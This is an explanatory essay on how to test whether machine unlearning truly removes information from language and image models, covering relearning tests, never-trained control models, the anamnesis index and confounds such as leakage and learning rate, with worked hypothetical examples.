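Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never learned their made-up birthdays. After training on some of them, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give 25%, and taking the best of several attempts raises the figure a little, so training on some birthdays helped little with the others. They had no such model for the facts from Llama's original training.

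In an early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining restored the forgotten information after every unlearning method. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. It isn't obvious why the duplicates had this effect, since training on one birthday would not supply the other.

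Feng and colleagues found a larger problem in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model that predates TOFU's fictitious author biographies, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about other authors. It had never learned facts about them, so the gain must have come from patterns that the questions share or from practice with the format. An evaluator could easily mistake the same gain in an unlearned model for surviving knowledge.

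This doesn't undermine the name test that Yoon and colleagues ran on TOFU, because an exact full name is much harder to guess than one option in four. So the same benchmark can give good or poor evidence, depending on the kind of answer required.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with a model trained from scratch without the forget set, which was feasible because the classifiers were small. The forget set held 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. The model trained without these pictures still labelled just under half of them correctly, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from the other pictures. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. After fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone, some of the unlearned models labelled nearly 100% of the forgotten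 pictures correctly, while the accuracy of the model trained without them did not change.

The experiment used unusual pictures because a model can correctly label a typical aeroplane picture it was never trained on, which leaves no room for recovery. A language model can likewise guess some facts it never learned, so those facts are unsuitable for the same reason.

When the researchers added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the never-trained control model also became slightly better at the forgotten aeroplanes it hadn't seen, presumably because it had learned something general about unusual aeroplanes. This gain didn't appear when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes.

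*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned language models with a retrained one by fine-tuning them directly on TOFU's forget set. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" regained the answers rapidly. A new unlearning method slowed relearning, but the retrained model learned the answers more slowly still. Since the retrained model learned the same answers from the same data, how easy the answers are to learn can't explain why the other models were faster, although the models' starting points may have differed.

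Never-trained controls are rare for facts learned in pretraining because they require retraining the model from scratch, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes as computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers usually teach an existing model a small set of facts by fine-tuning and then remove some of them. They can make a control with little compute by fine-tuning the original model on only the facts to retain. But if Deeb and Roger are right that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, this control is most practical for facts that behave least like the ones developers worry about.

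### Relearning time as a ratio

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, built the never-trained control into a measure of relearning speed, the *anamnesis index*:

anamnesis index = rt(unlearned model) / rt(never-trained model)

Here rt is the number of training batches a model needs to come within a margin α of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. Chundawat and colleagues suggest a margin of 5% to 10%. They noticed that some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy in a few steps but then took a very long time to reach the original level. Without a margin, these models would have looked thoroughly unlearned.

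The index is R / N, where R is the amount of training the unlearned model needs to relearn the information and N is the amount needed by a model that never had it. One minus the index is (N − R) / N, the same formula as for item-specific savings in people. An index of 1 means no savings, and a low index means the unlearned model learns the information much faster than the other model.

In one experiment, an image classifier unlearned one of ten classes of pictures. The index was 0.11 with one method and 0.81 with another, or savings of 89% and 19%. The method with the index of 0.11 had also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 84% to 20%, so a severely damaged model can still relearn quickly.

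With two other kinds of network, the index was 211 and 212. Chundawat and colleagues explain that the never-trained models reached the target almost at once, which made the index's denominator very small. More frequent measurements or a harder target would help. Chundawat and colleagues also suggest that an index far above 1 can mean that unlearning has changed the model enough for someone to detect it.

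An index above 1 doesn't even guarantee that the information is gone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar with rules at four levels, then on sequences that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could interpret them for much longer. The researchers tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a symbol's identity from the network's internal activity.

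In one of these networks, Luo and colleagues resumed training on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned to nearly their normal frequency. When they resumed soon after the network stopped using the rules, it relearned those at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. But it took longer than the randomly initialized network to relearn the lowest-level rules, even while the probe could still decode them almost perfectly. A new network learns these simple rules in very few steps, whereas retraining first had to undo their suppression in the fine-tuned one.

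The network with random weights is an imperfect control because it had to learn the retained rules as well as the deleted ones. It corresponds to a person learning their first list, so comparing it with relearning gives something like a raw savings score. A network trained from the start on only the retained rules would have shown how much of the speed-up at the upper levels was specific to the deleted rules.

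Developers can also aim directly for slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method that includes repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones. This may well erase information, but it may also make the model slower at learning anything, which would raise the anamnesis index even if the unlearned facts had survived.

### New facts in the same run

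An evaluator can find out whether an unlearned model has become slower at learning in general by teaching it matched new facts along with the forgotten ones. This design is the closest parallel to Nelson's mixed list. Neither Deeb and Roger's held-out test nor the anamnesis index includes matched new facts.

Made-up birthdays would suit the purpose. In an invented experiment, a model learns and then unlearns the birthdays of 100 people. A never-trained model gets the same general training without them. The evaluator then fine-tunes both models on those 100 birthdays mixed with 100 new ones, and tests them after one pass:

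| | Old facts | New facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Never-trained model | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The "old" facts are new to the never-trained model too, so its gap of 10 points means that they happen to be easier. The unlearned model's gap of 25 points includes this advantage. Comparing the two models on the old facts alone gives 20 points, but the unlearned model also does 5 points better on the new facts, so it is slightly better at learning birthdays in general. Subtracting one gap from the other removes both effects:

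surviving knowledge ≈ (70 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 15 points

The same design can rescue a relearning-time ratio. Suppose that unlearning has left the model slow to learn anything, and that the numbers of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy are:

| | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Never-trained model | 20 steps | 25 steps |

The unlearned model shows a saving of about 38% on the old facts, but a general slowdown in learning hides it. The model takes 40 / 25, or 1.6, times as long as the never-trained one to learn new facts. Its anamnesis index for the old facts is 20 / 20, or 1, which would suggest perfect unlearning if both models learned new facts equally fast. Dividing 1 by 1.6 to correct for the slowdown gives 0.625, or about 38% less time than expected.

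Two copies of a model are enough for this comparison if the evaluator swaps the lists between them, as experimenters can with two groups of people. The first copy learns and unlearns list A, the second does the same with list B, and both then train on A and B together. If A is easier, that widens the gap between old and new facts in the first copy and narrows it by the same amount in the second, so the average gap is unaffected.

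The evaluator could also leave some birthdays from each list out of the final fine-tuning. A correct answer for a left-out new birthday can come only from guessing or leakage. If the unlearned model gets 60% of the left-out old birthdays right and 28% of the left-out new ones, the 32-point difference can't come from reteaching. A never-trained model would still be useful to check that the two sets are equally easy to guess.

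These calculations assume that the effects simply add or multiply, an assumption also made when separating general from item-specific savings in people. They also assume that a fact the model has unlearned is otherwise like one it never knew, which is often false.

### Unequal starting points and training settings

Gradient ascent can make the right answer much less likely than it would be in a model never trained on the fact. Suppose the never-trained model gives the correct birth year a probability of 1%, while the unlearned model gives it 0.0001%. Both will almost always answer wrongly, but their losses are about 4.6 and 13.8. If each training step lowers the loss by 1, they need four and 14 steps respectively to reach a probability of 50%, where the loss is 0.7. Even if a surviving trace doubled the unlearned model's speed, that model would still need seven steps, three more than the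 never-trained model, and would seem to have no savings.

Incomplete unlearning has the opposite effect and gives the unlearned model a head start. *De-attribute to Forget* measures each model's gain from its own starting score, which removes the head start from the graph, but gains from different starting scores still aren't equivalent. Reporting the loss on the correct answer and the whole learning curve would at least show the difference.

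The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Deeb and Roger tried a range of learning rates and kept the best score on the held-out facts. They searched more widely for RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and found a setting that restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. With one badly chosen learning rate, they might have concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge. But the best of many scores may be partly luck, so a never-trained model should get the same search and number of steps.

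A long recovery run at a high learning rate might destroy some of the hidden facts it could have exposed. When Luo and colleagues raised the learning rate, the speed at which their networks stopped using deleted rules grew roughly in proportion to the rate, but the speed at which they lost their internal representations of those rules grew with its square. Tripling the rate would make the first change about three times as fast and the second about nine times as fast. This evidence is indirect, because their training suppressed rules instead of reviving them.

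Leakage is harder to fix through settings. WMDP contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and training on one would teach the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed similar questions, leaving 785 of 3,260. They point out that some targets can't be split. The ability to write code, for example, doesn't divide into independent facts, so we can't expect training a model on part of it to leave the rest unchanged.

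### When nothing comes back

A held-out test works by undoing suppression that covers many facts. Deeb and Roger note that it could fail if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the model, because exposing some facts would then not expose the others. Their frozen-layer experiment makes the test more credible for one kind of selective hiding, but not for every kind.

They define removal more strictly than any such test can check. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that, complete unlearning should leave the same weights either way, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

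I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) its weights afterwards. I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an evaluator recovers unguessable answers without reteaching them, the mutual information between Y and U(θ) can't be zero. If one attempt fails, another might still succeed.

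Some newer methods resist recovery. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports no benign relearning in a small Llama model that unlearned several topics in turn with a method called JensUn++. Siddiqui and colleagues found that their image classifiers resisted recovery better when unlearning had moved the weights further from the original ones, for example by adding random noise, but these classifiers were also less accurate on new pictures. A large distance between the old and new weights makes erasure more plausible but doesn't measure it, because two networks with very different weights can behave the same way.

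Luo and colleagues provide a clearer case of loss because they didn't rely on relearning alone. After very long fine-tuning, the probe could no longer detect the deleted rules, the network could no longer use them to predict what came next, and the rules at the lower three levels took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. Only the top-level rules were still faster to relearn, and we can't tell whether that advantage was specific to them because there was no comparison network trained only on the retained rules.
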